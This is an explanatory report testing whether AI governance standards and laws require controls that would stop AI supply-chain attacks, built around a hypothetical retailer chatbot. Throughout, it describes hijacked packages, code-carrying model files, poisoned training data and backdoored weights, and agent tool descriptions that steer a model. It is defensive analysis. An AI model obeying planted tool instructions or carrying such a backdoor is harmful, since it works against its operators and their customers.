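# Whether AI compliance frameworks are technically sufficient against AI supply-chain attacks

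## AI supply chains, compliance, and what would count as sufficient

Most of what goes into an AI system comes from outside the organisation that runs it. The system's AI supply chain includes its software packages, model, training data, the tools the model can call, and the services and pipelines that deliver them. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches a victim through one of these parts or its supplier, taking advantage of the victim's existing trust.

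Organisations that run AI systems often follow a compliance framework to persuade customers and regulators that they run them properly. A compliance framework is a published set of requirements that an organisation can declare it follows or that an outsider can assess it against. Four common ones are the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, the SOC 2 reports that accountants write about service companies, and the European Union's AI Act. Customers may well assume that a supplier that meets one of these is protected against supply-chain attacks. It is not obvious whether they are right, because the frameworks mostly concern how an organisation manages risk, while the attacks succeed or fail on details such as which version of a file a machine downloads.

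### What one chatbot depends on

Suppose a furniture retailer builds a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their orders. The retailer's developers might write a few thousand lines of code, and nearly everything else comes from outside the company.

Customers' messages first reach a model gateway, a program that puts many model providers behind a single address so the retailer can send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The gateway also holds the retailer's access keys for those providers. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a paper on attack-testing AI agents, notes that a compromise of a widely used gateway library can put malicious code in the path of every request. The retailer installs its gateway from PyPI, the main public registry (download service) for Python packages, along with the gateway's dependencies and their own dependencies. *The Grand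 Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a reference AI system built from 48 open-source projects. Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. The retailer needs only part of such a stack, but it may have no list of which part.

Easy questions go to an open model, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. The retailer gets it from Hugging Face, a registry that hosts more than two million models according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The model comes with a tokenizer, the file that splits text into the units a model reads. The weights may well be a compressed copy made by a stranger, because compressed models run on cheaper hardware. To run the model, the retailer also needs serving software, a container image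 (a ready-made operating environment) and graphics-card drivers. Hard questions go to a hosted provider, which can replace the model at the same address without telling anyone, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out.

The retailer wants the open model to sound like its own staff, so it fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. It takes a public dataset of customer-service dialogues and pays an outside firm to label the good answers. *Data*, an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of attack techniques, lists public datasets and labelling firms as ways in for an attacker.

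The chatbot's last components are two agent tools, one that looks up orders in the database and one that sends email. Both came from a public directory and connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. Each includes code and a written description that the model reads when it decides whether to call the tool. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool* explains that such tools attract attackers because whoever controls one may be able to use everything the agent's other tools can reach.

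Each of these suppliers has a build pipeline, the automated system that turns source code into a finished file and uploads it to a registry. The upload typically uses a publishing token, a secret that lets its holder release new versions. The retailer has a pipeline too. If its developers let an AI coding agent set up the project, the agent runs the install commands. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a study of such agents, reports that they install packages without inspecting the contents and that none of them ran an existing security tool first.

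### Five kinds of attack

Attacks on the retailer's chatbot fall into five kinds.

- Malicious or hijacked packages: an attacker publishes a harmful package under a name close to a popular one, or takes over a real package and releases a bad version of it.
- Malicious model files: the file that holds a model also holds code, which runs when somebody loads it.
- Poisoned data or weights: an attacker plants training examples, or alters the weights directly, so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants, often a backdoor that appears only when a trigger is present.
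- Malicious agent tools: a tool's code steals data, or its description contains instructions that steer the model.
- Hijacked build or release pipelines: an attacker takes control of the system that publishes a genuine component, so that the harmful version goes out by the official route.

One attack can belong to several kinds. In the LiteLLM compromise of early 2026, attackers got into the release pipeline of a popular gateway and used it to publish a backdoored package. Sorting attacks by kind is still useful because different safeguards work against different kinds. Malicious model files and poisoned weights both arrive as a download from Hugging Face, but they need different defences. A scanner can look for code inside a file, and a file format that stores only numbers leaves no place for code to run from. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint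 guidance from the cyber agencies of eight countries, recommends such formats and identifies few drawbacks. Neither defence stops poisoned weights, because they are just numbers.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* is NIST's reference vocabulary for attacks on AI. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that AI is software and inherits the usual weaknesses of software supply chains, such as reliance on other people's packages. But they limit their attack classes to those that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. Their supply-chain category therefore covers only data poisoning and model poisoning, and leaves packages, tool code and pipelines to conventional security practice. This is a defensible choice for a document about machine learning, but it causes trouble for anyone who uses the taxonomy as a complete threat list. For example, the eight agencies tag each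 risk in their guidance with a NIST identifier, but for malicious code in model files NCSC New Zealand could give only "Part of NISTAML.05", the identifier for the whole supply-chain category.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) is much more detailed, with 22 threat types in four groups. Seven types concern model files and their formats. Five concern tampering with data, weights or adapters (small add-on files that modify a model). Five cover dependencies and distribution, including lookalike package names, compromised registries and files swapped inside a build pipeline. The last five describe what happens after an attacker gets in, such as code running on load or tampered logs. Agent tools have a separate list of 14 threats. Cisco sells AI security products, and the report's comparison table gives only Cisco's framework full marks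 on all seven dimensions, so the table deserves little weight. The lists deserve more, because anyone can check them against known attacks, and all five kinds of attack appear in them. Tampered hardware, which MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* also counts, would make a sixth.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classifies 133 cases recorded between May and November 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. It puts seven under supply chain and 81 under misuse. Seven is probably an undercount of supply-chain attacks, since a stolen password rarely makes the kind of news story the database collects. More incidents are documented for open-source software in general. Ladisa and colleagues, cited in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, identified 107 attack vectors and validated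 them against 94 real incidents.

### Kinds of framework

"Compliance" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in who does the checking and in what happens to an organisation that fails.

| Kind | Example | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary risk framework | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody, unless a contract or law brings it in | Nothing directly |
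| Certifiable management-system standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body, in periodic audits | The organisation corrects the fault or loses its certificate |
| Audit report | SOC 2 | An accountant | The report records the fault, and customers decide what to do about it |
| Law | EU AI Act | Public authorities; for some systems, an outside assessor before sale | Fines, or an order to take the system off the market |
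| Control catalogue | NIST SP 800-53, a list of safeguards for US federal systems | Whoever imposes it, such as a government customer | Repairs to a deadline, or loss of permission to operate |
| Technical specification | SLSA, which sets out how to record the build that produced a file | A program, whenever a file arrives, if the operator switches it on | The program rejects the file |

In practice the kinds mix. A buyer can write the voluntary framework into a contract, and from then on failure has a price.

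What is checked matters as much as who checks it. In certification, an outside body states that an organisation meets a standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, which here means the retailer's procedures for finding and treating AI risks, so the certificate does not cover the chatbot itself. A Type 2 SOC 2 report comes closer to covering daily operation, because the accountant gives an opinion on how controls operated over a period. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on one date.

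Huwyler criticises the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act for calling for risk assessment without prescribing how to do it. He proposes his own taxonomy as the remedy, so he has some reason to overstate the gap, but the description is fair. Two organisations can therefore satisfy the same text with very different safeguards.

A hijacked package can send the retailer's keys to an attacker within minutes of installation, but auditors, accountants and authorities review evidence weeks or months later, and any penalty is financial or affects a certificate. Only the technical specification includes a check that can act before the downloaded code runs, and it works only if the operator has turned it on.

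### The sufficiency test

A framework is technically sufficient against an attack if meeting it would, in practice, have stopped the attack. The parts of a framework that stop attacks are its technical controls, which are safeguards carried out by software or hardware rather than policies or documents. Whether a given control is sufficient depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does the framework require the control?
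2. Does the text state it precisely enough to test?
3. Does anyone check it in operation?
4. Does it stop the attack when it is in place?

Requirements such as "software from third parties is reviewed" are very common. NCSC New Zealand similarly recommends that readers "implement supplier software verification processes", although its guidance sends technical staff elsewhere for the details. If the retailer's framework includes the sentence about review, the answer to the first question is yes.

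The requirement does badly on the second question. It specifies no reviewer or method, and it leaves unclear whether a model file or a tool's description counts as software. "Reviewed" could mean that an engineer read the code, that a scanner ran, or that someone emailed the supplier a questionnaire. Reading the code is not feasible at scale. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would need more than twelve years to read the 392 million lines in the stack that Cesarano and Monperrus measured. The retailer will therefore choose a lighter method, and an auditor will have no basis for objecting to it. A requirement for pinning is easier to test. Pinning fixes each dependency to one exact version or file hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents) so that it cannot change unnoticed. An assessor can test this in an afternoon by altering a file and checking whether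 the build stops.

On the third question, the auditor asks for evidence and receives the review policy and some records from the month when the developers chose their packages. But the gateway's maintainers keep publishing new versions, and the retailer's servers fetch them automatically. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes how an attacker can exploit this by publishing a legitimate component, waiting until people adopt it, and then pushing a malicious update. The attacker counts on dependencies getting most of their scrutiny when someone first considers them. The auditor can't use records of that first review to assess later updates.

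Even if competent people review every update, whether they stop an attack depends on its type. A reviewer may catch a crude malicious package and miss a well-disguised one. Reviewers of model files rely on scanners, and NCSC New Zealand cites 2025 research in which malicious files got onto popular sharing platforms without the security checks flagging them. A poisoned tool is harder still to catch, because the harm may lie in what its text leads the model to do. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the effects of a malicious shared skill (a packaged set of instructions for an agent) as invisible to hash checks on dependencies. Review does little against poisoned weights. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights in the way they can often audit open-source code. A matching hash shows only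 that the file arrived unchanged, not how the model was trained.

The requirement passes the first question and fails the other three, but it would be unfair to condemn a framework for one requirement. Probably no single control passes the fourth question against all five kinds of attack, so defenders combine several. A framework should be judged on whether its controls together leave any of the five kinds uncovered.

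### Missing requirements and failed controls

If the retailer holds a certificate and an attacker hijacks the gateway package and steals the retailer's provider keys, commentators will call the framework insufficient. They could mean that its text never called for pinning or any similar control, so the retailer met every requirement and still lost its keys. In that case, the remedy is to add the missing requirement to the text.

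They could also mean that the text did call for pinning but the control failed. Perhaps one build machine never had pinning. Or perhaps every machine had it, but the developers approved the malicious version themselves because it came from the supplier's own pipeline with valid signatures. Cesarano and Monperrus observe of the LiteLLM case that a hijacked pipeline can produce such signatures. Rewriting the framework would achieve little in either case; the retailer needs better enforcement or a better control.

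Anyone can find a missing requirement by comparing a standard's text with a list of attacks, but a failed control comes to light only through an incident report, a laboratory test or an audit of the running system. A breach at a certified company therefore does not by itself prove that the standard is defective, nor does a gap in a standard prove that it harmed anyone.

Some cases are hard to place on either side of the distinction. ISO/IEC 42001 tells an organisation to assess its own risks and act on them. A defender of the standard would say that it required pinning if pinning was the obvious answer to a risk the retailer should have spotted. The defender would add that general wording stays valid when attack methods change, while a detailed list would be out of date within a year. The second question of the test is harder to answer in the standard's favour, because an auditor can confirm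 that a risk assessment exists but has little in the text to judge its conclusions against. The defender could reply that competent auditors recognise bad assessments and reject them, but checking that claim would require evidence of how auditors behave, which the standard's text can't provide.

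## What the governance standards and laws require

Reading the texts is enough to answer the first two questions of the sufficiency test, on requirement and precision. Much depends on the verb, because an organisation that has to "document" its safeguards needs only a document, while one that has to "verify" them needs a test result. Whom a text binds also matters, and several of the texts below do not bind the furniture retailer.

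### The US risk framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It lists short outcome statements under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Three groups of outcomes (GOVERN 6, MAP 4 and MANAGE 3) deal with suppliers, and one outcome, MEASURE 2.7, deals with security.

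GOVERN 6, the broadest, calls for policies and procedures on risks from third-party software and data "and other supply chain issues". Its detailed outcomes name only one third-party risk, infringement of intellectual property or other rights. They also call for a contingency process for problems with third-party data or AI systems that the organisation deems high-risk. MAP 4 calls for the organisation to identify and document risk controls for its components. MANAGE 3 goes further and calls for it to monitor third-party resources regularly, apply controls to them, and include pre-trained models in its routine monitoring. MEASURE 2.7 calls only for security and resilience to be "evaluated and documented".

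If the retailer followed all these requirements in good faith, it would have a supplier policy, a plan for gateway failure, a list of components with a control for each, a security evaluation and some monitoring records. An assessor could confirm that all of them exist. But if the list gave "download only from PyPI" as the control for the gateway, nothing in the requirements' wording would let the assessor reject it, even though a hijacked package would also come from PyPI.

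Other passages let the organisation do less. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, and it lists accepting a high-priority risk as a possible response. Users may pick among the categories, and the listed actions "do not constitute a checklist". MEASURE 1.2 may be the most useful outcome for supply-chain security, although it does not mention suppliers. It calls for the organisation to regularly assess whether its existing controls are effective. This is close to the third question of the test, but it covers only the controls the organisation chose itself.

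NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 without evidence that it works. It said it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness in the future and encouraged users to judge whether it had helped them. NIST calls the framework a living document and expects to formally review it no later than 2028.

### The generative AI profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting. NIST's profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is usually called AI 600-1. NIST wrote it under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The profile was always voluntary, so the revocation did not change its legal status.

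AI 600-1 lists twelve risks, including "Value Chain and Component Integration". It explains that training data may be too large for people to vet, that developers reuse a small number of models because training new ones is hard, and that it may be difficult to tell which component caused a system to misbehave. The discussion focuses on poor transparency and accountability. It covers wrong labels in test datasets but not attackers, and data poisoning appears under a different risk, information security.

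The suggested actions address supply-chain attacks more directly. Under MEASURE 2.7, NIST suggests that organisations assess the likelihood and magnitude of threats "such as backdoors, compromised dependencies" and a dozen or so others, and that they red-team their systems for data poisoning. Under GOVERN 6, it suggests lists of approved providers, security terms in contracts, and checks of vendors and open-source tools against databases of known incidents and vulnerabilities. The most strongly worded action, under MANAGE 3, is to "Test GAI system value chain risks". Its bracketed examples include data poisoning, malware, labour practices and geopolitical alignment. No single test could cover all of these, and the action gives no method or pass mark for any of them.

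The profile mentions "provenance" often, largely because its public working group concentrated on four topics, one of which was content provenance, meaning where a piece of text or an image came from and whether a machine made it. Most of the actions that mention signatures, fingerprints or cryptography are about content provenance. The retailer could label every reply its chatbot writes and still have no record of who built the gateway. The profile does suggest that an organisation's inventory of AI systems include the sources, signatures and versions of data and the versions of the underlying models. This would amount to much of an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system, although it omits software packages. The preceding action suggests that organisations define exemptions from the inventory for generative AI embedded in other software.

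### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001

The two ISO standards use "shall" throughout, and an organisation must meet their requirements to be certified. In both, the main text covers the management system and an annex lists controls. The organisation compares the controls it has chosen with the annex, and may leave out annex controls if it records its reasons in a statement of applicability.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was written specifically for AI. Its controls require an organisation to have a process ensuring that what it uses from suppliers fits its own approach to responsible AI, and to "define and document a process for recording the provenance of data". The life-cycle controls cover requirements, testing, deployment, monitoring, technical documentation and event logs. The organisation must define its own testing measures and the criteria for using them.

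An auditor would probably accept a supplier procedure with a few completed assessments, a register of datasets and a test plan with results. The retailer's register might contain the line "customer-service dialogues, downloaded from Hugging Face, 3 March", which would meet the requirement even if the dataset contained a backdoor. After an attack, the retailer could use the register to identify which models to retrain, but the register does not keep poisoned data out.

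ISO/IEC 27001, the general information security standard, is older and more widely used than ISO/IEC 42001. The current edition dates from October 2022 and has 93 controls in its annex. Its supplier controls follow the same pattern as those of ISO/IEC 42001, in that processes "shall be defined and implemented to manage" security risks in the IT supply chain. Other controls are more specific. The organisation has to protect itself against malware, manage the installation of software on live systems securely, keep development and production apart, and follow a set procedure for changes. These are about as close as either ISO standard gets to a technical control against hijacked packages. An auditor would look for malware scanners, restrictions on who can install software, and a sample of change records.

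A companion document, ISO/IEC 27002, gives advice on carrying out each control. For the supply chain, it suggests checking that components are genuine and unaltered, for example with hash checks and digital signatures. These checks are very similar to pinning, but they are guidance, worded with "should". An auditor can ask the retailer why it does not check hashes, but cannot refuse a certificate merely because the retailer did not follow the companion document's advice. If the retailer had chosen hash checks as the treatment in its own risk assessment, the auditor could hold the retailer to them.

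### The SOC 2 criteria

SOC 2 reports use criteria that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants published in 2017, with explanatory notes revised in 2022. In the retailer's case, these criteria apply more to suppliers, such as the hosted model provider or a company that sells the gateway as a service, than to the retailer.

The criteria are short statements about what the company does. It restricts access to its systems and information. It authorises, tests and approves changes to software, data and infrastructure. It "assesses and manages risks associated with vendors and business partners". Another criterion is that the company has controls to "prevent or detect and act upon the introduction of unauthorized or malicious software". No other text in this section that applies to ordinary companies today describes what a hijacked package does.

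The company writes its own controls to meet each criterion, and the accountant tests them. For malicious software, a supplier might write "every laptop runs antivirus software", and the accountant would check a sample of laptops. Another supplier might write "the build rejects any package whose hash is not on the approved list", which is fully testable. Both suppliers can receive a clean report, so a customer learns little from the report's existence and has to read the controls inside it.

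The change and vendor criteria can also miss open-source software. A supplier's change procedure covers changes that its staff propose, so if a build automatically fetches the newest version of a package, there may be no ticket for the accountant to sample. Vendor reviews cover companies with contracts, which excludes the volunteer who maintains a small Python package. A careful supplier would cover both cases, but the criteria don't make that likely.

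### The EU AI Act

Unlike everything above, the AI Act is law, and its duties depend on an AI system's purpose. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people for credit or form part of a medical device. High-risk systems "shall be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, and for model poisoning through pre-trained components.

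No other text here is as explicit about poisoned data and weights. The duty falls on the provider, which is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Only the general duty of resilience covers malicious packages, model files that carry code, agent tools and hijacked pipelines. The provider's evidence would be its technical file, which must describe the cybersecurity measures and any pre-trained systems or outside tools used in development. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system.

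Suppose a bank built a credit-scoring system from the same parts as the retailer's chatbot. Article 25 would require the bank to have written agreements with its component suppliers, so that it gets the information and technical access it needs to comply. The article exempts suppliers who publish their components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. This exemption is reasonable because volunteers cannot negotiate contracts with every bank that uses their components. But it means the agreements don't have to cover the open-source packages and agent tools through which many supply-chain attacks arrive.

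None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The retailer's chatbot is in neither group. The main duty that applies to it under the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine.

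The Act leaves the details of Article 15 to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply. No harmonised standard for the Act existed when the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and this delay was a main reason for the proposal. Without a standard, "appropriate" means whatever a provider can defend to a regulator, so Article 15 fails the second question of the test.

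### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act sets separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires these providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce it by demanding information, evaluating models and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

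"Adequate" is no more precise than "appropriate", but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail here. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission received it in July 2025. Providers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply. Under its security commitment, a signatory defines a security goal that specifies the kinds of attacker it intends to withstand, then puts in place the safeguards needed to meet that goal. An appendix lists safeguards, and a signatory may replace any of them with an alternative that achieves the same objective. An assessor can work with this because the signatory has to name the kinds of attacker and its safeguards can be compared with the list.

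The commitment is meant to reduce the systemic risks from unauthorised access to a model, unauthorised release or theft, which is a narrower purpose than the word "security" suggests. A supply-chain attack begins with something harmful coming into the company, so protecting a model from theft only partly guards against it. A thief might well get in through a hijacked package, and safeguards against malware and disloyal insiders help with both threats. But a company could guard its weights well and still train on poisoned data.

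The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that the retailer, which fine-tunes an open model, becomes a model provider itself only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Fine-tuning on a furniture shop's few thousand dialogues uses far less. If the retailer buys answers to harder questions from a provider that signed the Code, it gets some assurance about how that provider protects its model, but none about the packages on its own servers.

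### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which means hardware and software placed on the EU market. This includes AI software that a company sells or otherwise supplies commercially. The Act would normally not cover a chatbot on a retailer's website, because that is a service the retailer runs, but it could cover a chatbot inside a phone app that the retailer distributes.

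The Act took effect in December 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with an early warning due within 24 hours. The remaining duties, including those on how to build the product, apply from 11 December 2027.

From that date manufacturers have to "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties", including open-source components that nobody sells, so that the components do not compromise the product's security. The Act's preamble gives examples of diligence, such as checking that a component receives regular security updates and looking it up in vulnerability databases. These checks catch neglected components better than hijacked ones, because a hijacked package is still receiving updates and its vulnerability is usually too new to be in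 any database. Manufacturers also have to protect programs against unauthorised modification and distribute their own updates securely, which is relevant to hijacked release pipelines.

The manufacturer must draw up a software bill of materials in a commonly used, machine-readable format, covering at least the product's top-level dependencies. An assessor can easily test this by comparing the file with the product, but the file only lists components and does not block anything. For a system like the one Cesarano and Monperrus measured, the minimum would cover the direct dependencies and omit the several thousand other packages they bring in.

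A high-risk AI system that is also a product under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection that Article 15 requires. For such systems, the Cyber Resilience Act, which is more concrete, may supply much of the detail that the AI Act leaves vague.

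### The texts side by side

In the table, "required" refers to the first question of the test, whether the text obliges the organisation to have a technical control against at least one of the five kinds of attack. "Testable" refers to the second question. The evidence column is a judgement about what a reasonable assessor would accept.

| Text | Who has to act | Core demand | Evidence likely to suffice | Required? | Testable? |
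|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | Nobody, unless by contract | Have supplier policies; evaluate and document security | Policies, a component list, an evaluation report | No | No |
| AI 600-1 | Nobody, unless by contract | Suggestions to assess, inventory and test | Test reports, vendor checks | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations seeking a certificate | Define and document processes for suppliers and data | Procedures, a data register, a test plan | No | Partly: the process exists or does not |
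| ISO/IEC 27001 | Organisations seeking a certificate | Manage supplier risk; protect against malware; control installation | Scanner settings, change records | Partly: exclusions possible with reasons | Partly |
| SOC 2 criteria | Service companies that commission a report | Prevent or detect malicious software; approve changes | Whatever shows that the company's own controls ran | Partly | Only once the company has written its control |
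| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Be resilient; counter poisoning where appropriate | The technical file | Partly: poisoning only | Not without a harmonised standard |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Makers of the largest models | Ensure adequate protection; set and meet a security goal | The security goal and matching safeguards | Partly: mainly against theft | Partly |
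| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, mostly from December 2027 | Exercise due diligence on components; list them; secure updates | A bill of materials, records of component checks | Partly | Yes for the list, hardly for diligence |

None of the texts gets a plain "yes" in both columns. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, but its one precise requirement is for a record. The retailer could lawfully run its chatbot in the EU in 2026 without either EU law requiring it to implement any technical controls, and the other texts apply to it only if it adopts them voluntarily or a customer requires them.

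### The designers' reply

Standards bodies and legislators would object that the table marks their texts down for leaving out specific controls, which they did deliberately. An appendix to NIST's framework lists its design principles, which include being "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", offering a catalogue of outcomes instead of "one-size-fits-all requirements", and suiting any AI technology. The approach is similar in the ISO standards and the AI Act. They are risk-based, so a small shop and a bank can do different amounts, and technology-neutral, so the wording still applies when the tools change. On this reasoning, specific controls belong in other documents that experts can revise more quickly.

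There are good reasons to keep requirements broad. A rule that every organisation must pin every dependency would have drawbacks, because a pinned package misses security fixes until somebody updates it, and a team of two developers may be slow to do so. Broad wording can also cover new kinds of component. The SOC 2 criterion on malicious software, for example, covers a harmful agent tool even though it was written years before such tools were common. NIST (2026) presents a mathematical proof in the tradition of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it says supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI. If the agency is right, a fixed list of safeguards will always need revising.

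The reply is weaker on wording, because a requirement can be both precise and neutral. "The build rejects any component whose hash differs from the approved one" names no product, programming language or type of component, so it applies equally to a package, a dataset and a file of weights, and an assessor can test it. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly calls for a machine-readable bill of materials without naming a format. Continuous monitoring also needs precise wording, since whoever does the monitoring must know what condition to watch for. The drafters could have written several requirements of this kind and let each organisation decide, according to risk, which of its systems they apply to.

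The claim that controls belong elsewhere holds only if the other documents contain them. For AI components in 2023, NIST's own framework gave little assurance of this. It suggests that organisations consider NIST's existing security publications, including the Cybersecurity Framework and the Secure Software Development Framework, but describes these as "outcome-based rather than prescriptive" too. It also lists gaps in existing guidance, including the inability to deal comprehensively with machine-learning attacks or consider the risks of third-party AI technologies.

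More detailed material has appeared since, such as MITRE's *SAFE-AI*, which recommends controls for AI systems from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and discusses the risk that remains after an organisation applies them. But neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to use such a catalogue. The AI Act has the best arrangement of the three because its harmonised standards carry legal weight, but those standards are late.

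Guidance on what to do after an attack is at an even earlier stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin that uses the US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence", announces a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants and lists an update of the agency's incident-response guidelines as future work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the planned guidance would cover incidents in the AI supply chain. An organisation that followed GOVERN 6 in 2023 therefore had to write its contingency process for third-party failures without this guidance.

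## What the technical catalogues and specifications add

Broad standards can reasonably leave specific controls to other documents if those documents exist and somebody has to follow them. NIST, the European standards body ETSI, MITRE and two industry groups have published lists that include controls such as pinning and signature checks. But few companies have to follow any of these lists, and two of the most relevant were still drafts in December 2026.

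### NIST's control catalogue and its AI overlays

SP 800-53, NIST's control catalogue, is mandatory for US federal agencies and the contractors that run systems for them. The fifth revision, published in 2020 and amended since, includes a family of twelve supply-chain controls. Within it, SR-4 requires an organisation to document and maintain the provenance (origin and history) of the components it has chosen to track, and SR-11 requires procedures for detecting counterfeit components and keeping them out.

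The catalogue's most useful control for this purpose is CM-14, which is in a different family, configuration management. Most requirements in the governance standards produce a record, but CM-14 requires an organisation to prevent the installation of software components it has specified unless they are digitally signed with a certificate it has approved. An assessor can test this by trying to install an unsigned file.

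However, few organisations have to apply it. NIST groups its controls into three baselines, for systems where a security failure would do low, moderate or high damage, and none includes CM-14 or SR-4. The high baseline does require cryptographic authentication of software before installation, but the agency chooses which software the control covers, so it could list its operating systems and leave out model weights. The furniture retailer has no duties under SP 800-53. Its hosted model provider may have some, but only for services it sells to the government.

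NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI through overlays, sets of adjustments to the controls for a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline, proposes an overview and four overlays, for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. The retailer's chatbot would need the overlays for generative AI and agents. Predictive AI comes first, and the examples are machine maintenance and screening job applicants.

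The proposed controls for that overlay include SR-4, SR-11 and SI-7, which concerns detecting unauthorised changes to software and information. SR-4 would be an addition, because the overlay assumes that an organisation already meets the moderate baseline, which does not include it. CM-14 is not on the list, which NIST describes as incomplete. The outline also has 11 sample entries, all of which change the explanatory discussion of a control. One also sets a parameter, but none changes the requirement itself. If the finished overlays look like this, assessors will have better guidance but no stricter requirements to apply.

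NIST intended to publish drafts of the overview and the first overlay by mid-2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. NIST's project website, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), still listed the January outline as the newest document after an update on 20 October 2026. The overlays will be optional for private companies, which NIST invites to use whichever suggestions suit them.

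### NIST's development guide and Cyber AI Profile

NIST published the final version of SP 800-218A in July 2024 as a guide to secure development for companies that make generative models, build systems on them or acquire them. It recommends that developers check training data for signs of poisoning before using it and supply hashes or signatures with their models. Anyone who acquires a model or dataset should first verify its integrity, provenance and security, according to the guide. This is good advice for the retailer, but it is not mandatory, and verifying the security of a set of weights is an unsolved problem. A mapping between the guide and SP 800-53 would help an agency turn the recommendations into mandatory controls. NIST (2025) described such a mapping as useful but dependent on resources.

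*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, giving each of the framework's outcomes a priority and advice. For six of the first nine supply-chain outcomes, the advice on securing AI systems begins "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." This is often correct, since a hijacked gateway package does much the same harm in a chatbot as in any other web service.

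Readers who don't know the standard practices will have to follow the profile's references to SP 800-53 and other lists. The profile's own additions mostly concern data. For example, it advises organisations to give the provenance of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware, and recommends an AI bill of materials. In November 2026 NIST's web page for the project, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST has to issue another public draft before a final version.

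### Lists from OWASP, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, includes the supply chain among its ten main risks for applications built on language models. Its entry, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025), recommends keeping a signed inventory of components and using models only from verifiable sources. It also recommends integrity checks with signatures and file hashes to make up for weak provenance. The entry describes AI bills of materials as an emerging area that organisations should evaluate.

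The supply-chain entry in OWASP's separate list for agent applications, from December 2025, extends pinning to prompts and tools. This is useful because a tool's description can steer a model without any change to the tool's code.

MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems, with mitigations for each. The mitigations include code signing, checking the hashes of AI files, and the AI bill of materials. Megas and colleagues cite only the bill of materials from ATLAS in the nine supply-chain entries. This is unfortunate because code signing and hash checks can stop a bad file, while a bill of materials can't.

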